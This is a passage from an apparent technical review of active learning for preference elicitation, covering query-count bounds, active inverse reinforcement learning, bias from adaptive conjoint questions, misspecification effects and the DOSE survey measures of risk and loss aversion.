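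$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

random decisions. Here $p_c$ is the density of cases near the threshold, which is 1 for uniform chances. At 95% confidence this comes to 369 decisions, and no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor. Making the estimate ten times as precise would take ten times as many random applicants, but only three more active questions.

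Mistakes raise both numbers. If the officer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. Finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so any selection rule needs at least about 13 questions on average. Asking each of seven questions three times and taking the majority answer uses 21 questions, and gets all seven right with a probability of 82%.

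This assumes that the officer is as reliable on close calls as on easy ones. Suppose instead that her probability of approval rises gradually, along a logistic curve that passes through 50% at the threshold and 73% at 0.1 above it. By the Fisher information formula, estimating a threshold near the middle of the range with a standard error of 0.01 then takes about 1,000 random questions. Even the best active selection, with every question exactly at the threshold, takes 400, so it reduces the number of questions by a factor of at most about 2.5. Halving the error takes four times as many questions with either method.

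### Policies with several weights

Suppose a policy has $d$ unknown weights, each with $1/\epsilon$ distinguishable values. This gives $(1/\epsilon)^d$ candidate policies, and identifying the right one takes at least $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ yes-or-no answers. This minimum grows linearly with the number of weights but only logarithmically with the precision.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes close to this minimum when every answer is correct. The utility function has $m$ non-negative weights that sum to 1. The algorithm works on one dimension at a time, constructing pairs of options whose comparison shows which half of the remaining range contains the true weights. It stops when the box of possible weights is so small that its centre is within $\epsilon$ of the true weights, which takes on the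 order of $m\log(\sqrt{m}/\epsilon)$ questions. With ten features and a precision of 0.01, this is nine searches of eight questions each, or 72 in total, if every question halves the range exactly.

When pairs are drawn at random, predicting the officer's choices can be much easier than recovering her weights. If she makes no mistakes, on the order of $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of her future choices. But no number of comparisons is guaranteed to reveal her weights. For example, if one applicant in every pair has both the higher income and the lower debt, the officer always picks that applicant, whatever her weights, so the analyst can predict her choices perfectly without learning anything about how she trades income against debt.

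Mistakes can solve this problem. Suppose the officer prefers an applicant with 10,000 more income 73% of the time, and one with 10,000 less debt 88% of the time. The logistic model converts these rates to utility gaps of 1 and 2, so debt counts twice as much as income. Ge and colleagues explain that a structured noise model adds information to each answer. They extend an earlier result that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(m+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ after $n$ random comparisons, as long as the pairs vary in every direction. The accuracy of the weights then depends on the accuracy of the assumed link between utility gaps and mistakes.

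Mistakes also make it much harder to predict which option has the higher utility. Under the logistic model and Thurstone's, the number of random comparisons needed can grow exponentially with $1/\epsilon$. The proof uses pairs that are almost exactly tied, so that each answer is nearly a coin flip. This matters less to someone who wants to forecast the officer's answers, because nobody can predict the answers to such pairs much better than chance anyway. Ge and colleagues also prove that the number grows much more slowly when the options' features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

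The active algorithm handles mistakes by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The number of questions needed for its guarantee grows polynomially, which theorists call "efficient", but it can still be very large. With five features, a precision of 0.1, utilities between 0 and 1 and the standard logistic model, the formula requires more than 25,000 repetitions of each question. These assumptions describe a very noisy decision-maker, who would choose the best possible option over the worst only 73% of the time. Even so, the 72 questions in the earlier example don't indicate how many a survey of real people would need.

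### When active questions save little

Some policies take many questions to find even if the decision-maker never makes a mistake. Suppose there are 100 types of applicant and the officer approves all but one of them. Each approval rules out only one candidate for the exception, so finding it takes about 50 questions on average and up to 99. The order of the questions makes no difference, so random questions do just as well if they never repeat a type. Seven questions might be enough if each answer ruled out about half of the remaining candidates.

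This can happen even with a linear rule on two features. If the 100 types lie evenly around a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them and leave the other 99 on the approved side. Ge and colleagues cite a result of this kind when they note that active learning does not generally improve the growth rate for linear rules. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by constructing questions. In the circle example, an analyst could invent applicants twice as far from the centre. The officer would reject about a third of these, and a binary search would find the one rejected type in about eight questions. This works only if her rule stays linear for applicants unlike any she has seen.

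Savings also disappear if the analyst assumes nothing about how one decision relates to another. With 20 situations and two possible actions in each, there are $2^{20}$ possible policies. Each question halves the candidates, which is the best a yes-or-no question can do, but the analyst still has to ask about all 20 situations. As Melo and Lopes note in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, active selection can bring only a negligible improvement when every policy is possible. To help more, it needs a restricted class of policies, in which the answer for one situation gives information about others.

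But a restricted class may not contain the true policy. Suppose the officer also considers job history, which the analyst's threshold model leaves out. A fifth of applicants fall in a middle band where she approves 55%, and the model cannot predict which ones. The analyst only wants to know whether the threshold should go below the band or above it. Telling a 55% approval rate from a 45% one with 95% confidence takes about 270 answers from inside the band. Choosing questions at random would take about 1,350, because only one in five would fall in the band. Active selection needs a fifth as many questions, but still far more than seven.

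In general, the number of active questions grows in proportion to $(\nu/\epsilon)^2$, where $\nu$ is the share of cases that even the best rule in the class gets wrong and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the analyst will accept. In the example, $\nu$ is 9% and $\epsilon$ is 2%. Repeating a question helps with random mistakes but not here, because the officer would judge the same applicant's job history the same way each time. The analyst has to ask about different applicants in the band, or add job history to the model.

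### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Whether we can learn anything about the officer's preferences from an answer also depends on how hard the decision is. Suppose a default costs the bank 10,000 and turning away a good customer costs it 2,000. An officer who minimises the expected loss should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 10/(10 + 2) = 0.83. Laidlaw and Russell study the reverse problem, inverse decision theory, which uses observed decisions to infer the costs a decision-maker has in mind. The threshold determines the ratio of the two costs, so the formula for the number of random decisions needed to find a threshold applies directly.

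If every applicant were certain to repay or certain to default, the officer would approve the first kind and reject the second, however she weighed the two mistakes. The density $p_c$ would be zero, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that every method would then have, for some decision-maker, at least a 50% chance of missing the cost parameter by $\epsilon$ or more, however many decisions it observed. The fewer applicants there are near the threshold, the more decisions are needed. At a density of 0.1, finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes 3,690 random decisions instead of 369. An analyst who can choose the cases avoids most of these extra decisions by asking about applicants whose repayment is uncertain.

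The decision-maker need not be perfect. If the officer ignores some of the information in the file, and the analyst knows which, the formula stays the same once the analyst calculates the chances from the information the officer uses. If the analyst doesn't know which information the officer ignores, the upper bound grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, and the proof requires an additional smoothness condition. If the analyst knows only that the officer's decisions are close to optimal, the analyst cannot identify the costs even with unlimited data.

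Both the analyst and the officer must also know the true chances of repayment. This is a strong assumption, because an officer who is too optimistic about every applicant would look more willing to risk a default than she is. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that such probabilities are rarely known in practice, and that people may not minimise expected loss.

### Knowing when to stop

An analyst who wants to predict a fixed list of comparisons can stop once the likely winner of every pair is clear. Zhao and Jun, whose greedy rule asks about the pair whose winner is least certain, also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. After a warm-up phase, it works in rounds, halving its target error each time. Each round allocates questions so that the estimated utility differences for the remaining pairs meet the target, then drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds it. When no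 pairs are left, the algorithm asks the decision-maker the questions from all the rounds again and fits the final estimate to the new answers alone. The repetition is necessary because the confidence bound applies only to questions chosen without reference to the answers.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm stops after a bounded number of questions, and with the same probability its final estimate predicts the preferred option correctly in every pair. The main term in the bound is

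$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{\lvert z^\top\theta^*\rvert^2}$$

where $z$ is the difference between two options' features, $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\lambda$ is the share of questions given to each pair. The numerator is the variance of the estimated utility difference, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. A pair with half the utility difference therefore needs four times the precision. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same kind of guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, their main term exceeds it by at most a constant, which is below 1 if no utility difference exceeds 1 and about 19 if some reach 5.

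These results describe how the number of questions grows, but would not help with planning an interview. By the paper's formula, the warm-up alone takes more than 150,000 answers for two features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence. The results also assume that the response model is correct, and this assumption matters more as answers accumulate, because a small error in the model does not average out.

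The greedy rule has no general guarantee, but Zhao and Jun analyse one example in which it needs far fewer questions than a G-optimal method. Each question isolates one of $d$ weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight $\epsilon$. The G-optimal method keeps asking about all the weights until it has settled the small one, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ questions. The greedy rule moves on from the easy weights and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With ten weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the counts are 1,000 and 110 questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

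One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about which of two chatbot replies is better. A fixed language model turned each reply into numbers, and the algorithm learned a utility function linear in those numbers from batches of 50 comparisons. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out judgments more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. Uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but nearly matched the greedy rule by the end, while a D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving. The utilities learned with the greedy rule also picked better replies from sets of eight, as judged by two other models, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

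The more elaborate algorithm was tested only in simulation, using a practical version with a warm-up of just 75 answers. The task had 15 weights and 100 pairs, 40 of which were close to ties. After about 10,000 answers and again after 20,000, the algorithm had settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives, judging by its estimated confidence intervals. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept asking about the near-ties, which all varied in similar directions, and left many easy pairs unsettled. Even the practical version needed at least 100 answers per pair to settle the preferences, so it suits large labelling projects much better than a single officer who has only an hour.

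### Learning from demonstrations

In tasks such as driving, one decision affects which decisions come next. Active inverse reinforcement learning chooses the situations in which an expert demonstrates such a task, and estimates the reward behind the expert's behaviour. Melo and Lopes extend generalized binary search to this problem. They start from a finite list of candidate rewards and work out the best action in every situation under each one. Their algorithm usually asks about the situation where the weighted candidates disagree most about the best action. If no situation divides the candidates well, but two situations have different predicted actions even though only one candidate treats them differently, the algorithm asks about one of the two at random.

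After $t$ questions, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate from a list $H$ is at most

$$\lvert H\rvert(1-\lambda)^t$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the questions split the candidates well and the expert makes few mistakes. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, and the analyst assumes 15%, since the proof requires an overestimate. Then $\lambda$ is at most 0.069. With 1,000 candidates, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success after about 140 questions, and a million candidates raise this to only about 240. The proof also requires a single best action in every situation under each reward, and a chain of situations linking any two, in which neighbours differ for only one candidate. The second condition fails when every policy is possible.

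Imitating an expert well may not require knowing the exact reward. Once the learner knows that braking at a red light is better than accelerating, asking how much better does not improve its policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for selecting questions. Reward-EIG maximises the expected information gain about the reward. PAC-EIG maximises information about where the current policy goes wrong, classing the policy's action as correct, approximately correct or incorrect relative to each alternative. The goal of PAC-EIG is a policy whose regret, the loss relative to the best policy, is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

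Their proof divides the total uncertainty by the least that a question can reveal. As long as no policy meets the goal, there is at least one situation where a demonstration yields a minimum amount of information. The expected number of demonstrations is therefore at most

$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,\lvert A\rvert^2(\lvert A\rvert-1)^3\,\lvert S\rvert}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

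for $\lvert S\rvert$ situations and $\lvert A\rvert$ actions. Here $h_{\max}$ is the largest possible initial uncertainty, $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks better actions, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. This was the first such bound for experts who make mistakes, but it is very loose. With only ten situations, two actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, it comes to about 23 million demonstrations.

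The simulations needed far fewer demonstrations. They used gridworlds, boards on which an agent moves from square to square and collects rewards, and the algorithm was given the simulated experts' $\beta$. One board had three types of obstacle with unknown penalties and a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. Both information rules found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. An earlier rule, which selects situations where the expert's actions are hard to predict, learned nothing. It selected the jail every time, because all actions there are equally good and the expert chooses among them at random.

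On a 10 × 10 board with two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that weights squares by how often the policy visits them reached zero regret by the 50th question. Plain PAC-EIG did no better there than Reward-EIG or an older rule of querying where the current policy risks the largest loss, so the advantage came from the weighting. But in the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues attribute the zero-regret result to plain PAC-EIG. When the agent could start anywhere on an 8 × 8 board, learning the reward coincided with learning a good policy, and the older risk-based rule roughly matched both new ones.

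A demonstration can be a single action or a whole sequence. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues compared the two on similar boards, where full demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps. One full demonstration was more useful than one single-action question, but less useful than asking for as many separately chosen single actions as the demonstration had steps. The better choice depends on the expert's time, since driving for a minute in a simulator may be easier than judging dozens of unrelated snapshots.

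## Simulated decision-makers and the effect of wrong assumptions

The theoretical guarantees hold only if the response model is correct and the policy stays fixed. Simulation can show what happens when these assumptions fail. A researcher writes down a policy, has a computer answer queries according to it, and runs the selection rule as if the policy were unknown. Because the researcher knows the true policy, they can measure the error in the estimate exactly, which is impossible with a real loan officer. They can also break one assumption at a time, for example by changing the policy's weights halfway through. But simulation can't show how often or how badly real people break the assumptions.

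### Simulated moral preferences

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. They based the simulations partly on an earlier study with human participants. In one question from that study, the first patient worked 10 hours a week, had three elderly dependents and had waited five years, while the second worked 30 hours, had no dependents and had waited one year. Both would gain 25 years of life. Participants answered 60 such questions a day for ten days. For many participants, the weights that best fitted their answers varied considerably from day to day. On some repeated questions, participants departed from their own most common answer 10–18% of the time.

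Each simulated person had a linear utility function over 3 to 15 features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The person answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and the researchers tested the resulting estimate on 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

The simulations compared two active methods with a random baseline. The boundary method selects the pair closest to the boundary of the current fitted rule, much like uncertainty sampling. The Bayesian method is BALD, the information-gain rule. All three methods fit the same kind of linear classifier to the answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of questions. Both active methods were more accurate than the baseline as long as preferences stayed fixed and the other assumptions held.

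**Changing preferences.** In one set of simulations, each decision-maker's weights changed once, partway through the questions. Some decision-makers reduced their policy to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, BALD recovered well from early changes. When decision-makers kept only their most important feature after 10 questions, BALD overtook the random baseline within about 10 more questions. When they switched to entirely new weights, it needed up to 20 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods generally did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse.

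When a person changes how they decide during questioning, random questions have an advantage because they aren't chosen using outdated answers, whereas an active method keeps refining distinctions that the person no longer makes. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first answers or giving older ones less weight. Both require the analyst to expect a change, and discarding 20 of 50 answers leaves 30 to learn from.

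Other simulations tested misspecification by using people whose policies a linear model cannot represent. Some followed short decision trees, with rules such as favouring patients over 50 whatever their exact age. Here BALD was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons when there were many features, but with few features both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. Others used interactions, such as giving dependents more weight when the patient is young. Both active methods kept an advantage when there were few interactions relative to the number of features. A third group used features that were missing from the analyst's data. As more features were missing, all the methods became less accurate and the differences between them shrank.

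Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of random variation. Response noise adds a random error to the difference between two utilities, so it mostly affects choices where the utilities are close. BALD remained more accurate than random questions even when this noise was high, and at a standard deviation of 2 its advantage appeared after as few as 20 questions. The boundary method lost its advantage as the noise grew. Preference noise redraws the person's weights around a fixed average before every answer, and it eliminated the advantage of both active methods at almost every level tested.

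Part of this contrast may come from the amount of noise. With five features, response noise with a standard deviation of 2 reverses about 12% of answers to random comparisons, while preference noise at a setting of 1 reverses about 20%. An algorithm can also reduce the effect of response noise by asking about patients who differ greatly on several features, because the same error then matters less. This doesn't help with preference noise, because larger differences between the patients magnify the variation in the weights too.

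### The dispute over balanced questions

Marketing researchers have argued about whether active selection distorts estimates even when the model is correct. They use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature of a product is worth to a buyer, which is called the feature's partworth. In adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used commercial method, buyers rate how strongly they prefer one product to another, and the software chooses pairs whose estimated utilities are as close as possible, a criterion called utility balance. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that utility balance makes estimated partworths too high, and that the error is proportionally larger for smaller partworths.

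They show this with just two questions. Suppose a pocket on a laptop bag is worth $w_1$ to a buyer and a handle is worth $w_2$, where $w_1$ is the larger but less than twice $w_2$. The most balanced first question compares a bag that has only the pocket with one that has only the handle. The answer is

$$a = w_1 - w_2 + e$$

where $e$ is an error that averages zero. The software next asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, by comparing a bag that has it with a plain one. If $a$ is positive, it asks about the handle, and the analyst estimates the pocket's value by adding $a$ to the second answer. If $a$ is negative, it asks about the pocket, and the analyst estimates the handle's value by subtracting $a$. In both cases, the feature that the software didn't ask about tends to have been favoured by the first error. The average bias is the same for both features:

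$$E[\hat w_1] - w_1 = E[\hat w_2] - w_2 = -\int_{-\infty}^{\,w_2-w_1} e\,f(e)\,de > 0$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the error.

For example, suppose the pocket is worth 30 and the handle 20. The first error is equally likely to be +20 or −20, and the second answer is exact. If the error is positive, $a = 30$ and the software asks about the handle, so it estimates 20 for the handle and 50 for the pocket. If the error is negative, $a = -10$ and the software asks about the pocket, so it estimates 30 for the pocket and 40 for the handle. The average estimates are 40 for the pocket and 30 for the handle. Both are 10 too high, which is a third of the pocket's value but half of the handle's. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* gives the full proof. Its last sentence says that the larger partworth has the larger relative bias, but its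 formulas show that the smaller one does.

Hauser and Toubia compare the general effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. The question that looks most balanced out of many probably does so partly because of earlier errors, so the real answer tends to be further from zero than predicted.

In one simulation, 1,000 identical buyers each answered 20 questions about ten features, with true partworths from 10 to 100. The estimates were 18% too high for the smallest partworth and about 12% too high for the largest. The bias disappeared when the questions stayed the same but the answers had new random errors, which shows that it came from the link between each question and the errors in earlier answers.

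The bias was modest, but it could change a business decision. Analysts convert partworths to dollars by comparing them with the partworth of a price cut. In this simulation the price cut had a small partworth, which was overestimated more than those of most features, so the dollar values of those features came out too low. The most valuable feature was worth $150 to buyers but was estimated at $142, so a firm that could add it for $145 would wrongly have left it out.

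Utility balance also made the estimates less precise, with an efficiency loss of 26.5% compared with a fixed set of questions that varied the features independently. If every pair is a near-tie, the ratings are all close to zero and give little information about the overall size of the partworths. Hauser and Toubia suggest asking along the direction in which the partworths are most uncertain, which produced a bias of at most 1% in earlier simulations. They also suggest having buyers choose between products instead of rating the difference, since balanced choices can be efficient. They tested one adaptive choice-based method and found no relative bias.

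### The likelihood reply

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that analysts can ignore how the questions were selected if they follow the likelihood principle. This principle holds that all the information in the data about the parameters is in the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameters. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, write out the argument for surveys in which people make choices. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $x_t$ for each question and $a_t$ for its answer, the probability of the whole survey is

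$$\prod_t P(a_t \mid x_t, \theta)\; Q(x_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers})$$

The selection rule $Q$ uses only what the analyst has already seen, so it doesn't depend on $\theta$ and cancels when the analyst compares parameter values. In the laptop bag example, once the analyst knows the first answer was −10, the fact that the software then asked about the pocket adds no information about the buyer. The analyst would reach the same posterior if a coin flip had chosen that question.

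Both sides can be right because their claims concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia fix one buyer's partworths and average over all the answers the buyer might have given, while Liu, Otter and Allenby start from the answers the buyer actually gave. If the errors are normally distributed and the analyst begins with no information about the partworths, the Bayesian estimate in the two-question example is the same one Hauser and Toubia show to be biased, so the reply doesn't remove the bias. But if buyers' partworths are distributed as the analyst's prior assumes, the Bayesian estimates are correct on average across buyers. Bayesian estimates also converge on the truth with enough data, even if they are biased in small samples.

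The argument holds only if the analyst keeps every answer that influenced a later question. Danaf and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 people who each chose 16 times among three transport subscriptions or none. The first two menus were random, and the later ones offered options that each person seemed likely to prefer. The simulated people valued access to public transport at 100 dollars a month on average. Choices from the first three menus gave an estimate of 96 dollars, while choices from the third menu alone gave 191. Leaving out the first two menus caused less error as people made more choices, but some estimates were still clearly wrong with all 14 later menus.

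Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia had left data out in the same way. In the simulation with identical buyers, the software used each buyer's initial feature ratings to choose pairs, but the analysis ignored those ratings. This criticism doesn't apply to the two-question derivation, which uses both answers. It apparently doesn't apply either to another Hauser and Toubia simulation, which estimated partworths with the commercial software's own method. In that simulation, the overall bias was 4.21 points with utility balance and 0.11 without it.

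The response model must also allow for differences between people. When Hauser and Toubia gave simulated buyers different partworths and fitted one regression to everyone's answers, the estimates were 41% too low on average. The software had asked each buyer more about features that the buyer valued less. In the two-question example without errors, each buyer's answers still reveal both partworths exactly, so the pooled regression causes the bias. Danaf and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person separate weights. They acknowledge that their argument assumes that the model is correctly specified and that preferences either stay stable or change in a way the model describes.

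### When the model is wrong

The likelihood reply fails when the model is misspecified, because the best-fitting parameters then depend on which cases the analyst asks about. Suppose a loan officer gives each applicant a credit limit of $s^2$, in units of 100,000 dollars, where $s$ is a credit score between 0 and 1. The analyst wrongly assumes that the limit is proportional to the score, $\beta s$. If scores are spread evenly, the least-squares value of $\beta$ is 0.75. An information-gain rule that assumes constant noise would select only applicants with a perfect score, because $\beta$ affects their predicted limit the most. Those applicants all get 100,000 dollars, so the estimate of $\beta$ is 1. The model fits these answers perfectly, so the analyst sees no sign of the error, but it predicts a limit of 50,000 dollars for an applicant with a score of 0.5, whose true limit is 25,000.

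Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study this problem. They measure active learning bias as the extra loss relative to the best rule in the analyst's class, on the cases where the analyst will use the estimate:

$$\text{ALB} = \frac{E[\text{loss after active selection}]}{E[\text{loss of the best rule in the class}]} - 1$$

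In the credit example, the average squared error is 0.033 with active selection and 0.0125 with the best proportional rule, so the bias is 1.67. More questions of the same kind would not reduce the bias.

Sloman and colleagues first simulated decisions that followed a quadratic curve, with 100 questions in each of 1,000 experiments. When they fitted a quadratic or cubic model, questions chosen for information gain reduced the error faster than random questions, though both methods ended with about the same error. When they fitted a straight line, the questions chosen for information gain produced worse predictions than random ones. The bias tended to be greater the further the true curve was from the best straight line. It came from asking about unrepresentative cases rather than from early answers misleading the algorithm, because in this kind of regression the answers don't affect which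 questions come next.

The researchers then simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles that could win or lose them money. The analyst's model was expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its true probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, active selection reached the best fit sooner than random selection. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. The researchers chose settings for prospect theory that no version of expected utility theory could imitate. For these people, active selection led to worse predictions of choices across all 200 gambles than random selection did.

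This result is worse for active learning than most of those in Keswani and colleagues' simulations of misspecification, where the methods usually ended up with similar accuracy. However, Keswani and colleagues count wrong predictions, while Sloman and colleagues use a loss that also penalises confidence in a wrong prediction, so poor calibration can increase it.

One remedy is to assume more noise than the answers contain. In the straight-line simulations, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the active learning bias. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues kept the questions chosen under the lower setting and raised the assumed noise only when fitting the model. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the improvement came almost entirely from more cautious predictions, not from better questions. In the credit example, assuming more noise would widen the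 range of limits the analyst considers plausible, but the central prediction for a score of 0.5 would still be about 50,000 dollars. The analyst could therefore draw only weaker conclusions from the same number of answers.

Sloman and colleagues also recommend testing for misspecification, using more flexible models such as Gaussian processes, and adding exploratory questions. In the credit example, a few questions about applicants with mid-range scores would show that the limits don't lie on a straight line.

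### Choosing questions that limit the damage

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, try to build protection against misspecification into the selection rule. They start by splitting the expected squared error into three parts. With $f^*$ for the true policy, $\bar f$ for the best rule in the analyst's class and $\hat f$ for the current estimate, the error on future cases is

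$$E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

Misspecification causes the first part, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second part measures how far the estimate is from the best available rule. The third depends on whether the two errors are in the same direction. If the best rule sets a credit limit $10,000 too high and the estimate adds another $5,000, the total error is $15,000. If the estimate is $5,000 below the best rule, the total error is $5,000. Tang and colleagues call these two cases amplification and de-amplification.

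Their first rule, R-I, multiplies a question's expected information gain by a factor that rewards representative questions:

$$\text{R-I}(x) = \text{EIG}(x)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D(\text{questions so far plus } x)}{D(\text{questions so far})}\right)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the questions differ from the cases where the analyst will use the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to keep them similar. In the credit example, another question about a perfect score would lose value because it would do little to make the sample more representative.

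The second rule, R-IDeA, also favours questions whose answers should move the estimate back towards the truth. These questions can't be identified directly, because the true policy and the best rule in the class are both unknown. The algorithm therefore trains a second model to fit the existing answers while disagreeing with the current estimate, and gives more weight to questions on which the two models differ widely.

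Tang and colleagues compared R-I and R-IDeA with random selection and ordinary information gain in three simulations with misspecified models. The first fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve. R-IDeA predicted best, followed by R-I and then the two older methods. R-IDeA did about as well as a version that was given the true best-fitting line, so the second model seems to have been an adequate substitute for that line. The third part of the error is always zero for a straight line fitted by least squares, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with the difference between it and any other line. R-IDeA's advantage must therefore have come from getting closer to the best line.

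The other two simulations involved locating the sources of a signal and choosing when to take blood samples to track a drug. R-IDeA again had the lowest prediction error, even though it asked less representative questions than the other three methods. Good predictions under misspecification therefore don't always require representative questions, though the results don't establish that de-amplification was responsible for R-IDeA's lower error.

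None of these simulations involved human preferences. The analyst must also choose settings for the new rules. Tang and colleagues found that the three properties are linked, so a change meant to make the questions more representative can also alter how informative or de-amplifying they are. They leave how to choose the settings automatically to future work.

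## Experiments with people in economics, psychology and marketing

Outside simulations, researchers don't know the true policy, so they judge an estimate by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely two estimates of the same person agree. Validity is whether the estimate captures what it is meant to capture, which researchers usually test by checking whether it predicts decisions that weren't used to make it. If a badly worded question made every loan officer look more averse to debt than she is, each officer could still answer it the same way every time, so the estimate would be reliable but wrong. Researchers also record how long people take to answer, because ten hard questions can take longer than twenty easy ones.

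### Risk, losses and patience

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a multiple price list. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount of money, which rises from row to row. The row where a person switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced an adaptive alternative called dynamically optimized sequential experimentation, or DOSE. People choose between a coin-flip gamble and a sure amount, one pair at a time, and DOSE picks each new pair using their earlier answers.

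DOSE assumes that people value a gain or loss of $x$ dollars as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\rho} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\rho} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

People with $\rho$ below 1 are risk averse about gains. With $\rho = 0.7$, for example, a 50% chance of $10 is worth the same as $3.71 for certain. The other parameter, $\lambda$, is the weight given to losses relative to gains. People with $\lambda$ above 1 are loss averse, and those with $\lambda$ below 1 are loss tolerant.

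The two parameters have to be estimated together. If someone is only just willing to flip a coin to win $10 or lose $5, then $\lambda = 2^{\rho}$, which is 2 if $\rho$ is 1 but only 1.6 if $\rho$ is 0.7. The first four of DOSE's ten questions about risk therefore involved only gains, to narrow down $\rho$ before the questions about losses. The response model is logistic, with a separate consistency parameter for each person, so later answers can outweigh an early mistake.

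The prior is uniform, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 4.6 and $\rho$ between 0.2 and 1.7. These ranges cover the estimates for 120 students in earlier laboratory experiments. DOSE then selects the question with the highest expected information gain, although the survey used a slightly different version of the formula. The survey company's website could not run the algorithm live, so the researchers computed every possible path through the questions in advance.

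To measure how much the choice of questions matters, Chapman and colleagues fed the 120 students' existing answers to 140 questions into the same Bayesian estimation method in DOSE's order and in random order. After 20 questions, DOSE's estimates differed by an average of 12% from those based on all 140 answers, compared with 21–22% for random questions. Random selection needed about 45 questions to match the accuracy of 20 DOSE questions on loss aversion, and about 55 on risk aversion.

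They also compared DOSE with standard methods on 10,000 simulated people. The average error in both parameters was 21% after 10 DOSE questions and 15% after 20, compared with 36–37% for price lists. A menu of six gambles, which measures only risk aversion, had an error of 35%. A later paper, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024), again describes DOSE as about twice as accurate as established methods. Adaptive selection accounts for only part of this advantage, because the methods also differ in the format and number of questions.

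The simulated people also followed the model that DOSE assumes. When the researchers gave DOSE a different utility curve, its estimates of risk aversion ranked people almost as accurately; their correlation with the true ranking was 0.75 instead of 0.79. Refitting the correct curve to the same answers recovered the lost accuracy. Using the wrong curve here is a mild misspecification, since both curves describe the same kind of preference.

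### The US survey

In 2015, 2,000 US adults answered ten DOSE questions about risk and losses and ten about patience, and completed several standard measures. They earned $9 on average in real money. About six months later, 1,465 of them took the survey again. The correlation between the DOSE estimates from the two surveys was 0.40 for loss aversion, 0.45 for risk aversion and 0.47 for patience. The correlations for the price lists were lower, at 0.26 and 0.29 for risk aversion and 0.20 and 0.28 for patience.

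DOSE was also faster. The median participant took 115 seconds for the ten questions on risk and losses and 107 seconds for the ten on patience, including instructions. The first price list, which also measured patience, took 259 seconds with its instructions. Participants in the lowest quarter on a cognitive test took 34 seconds longer on the price lists than those in the highest quarter, but about the same time on DOSE. The quickest measure, a question about investing in a risky project, took 33 seconds and had a correlation of 0.33 between surveys, so a researcher with very little time might prefer it to DOSE.

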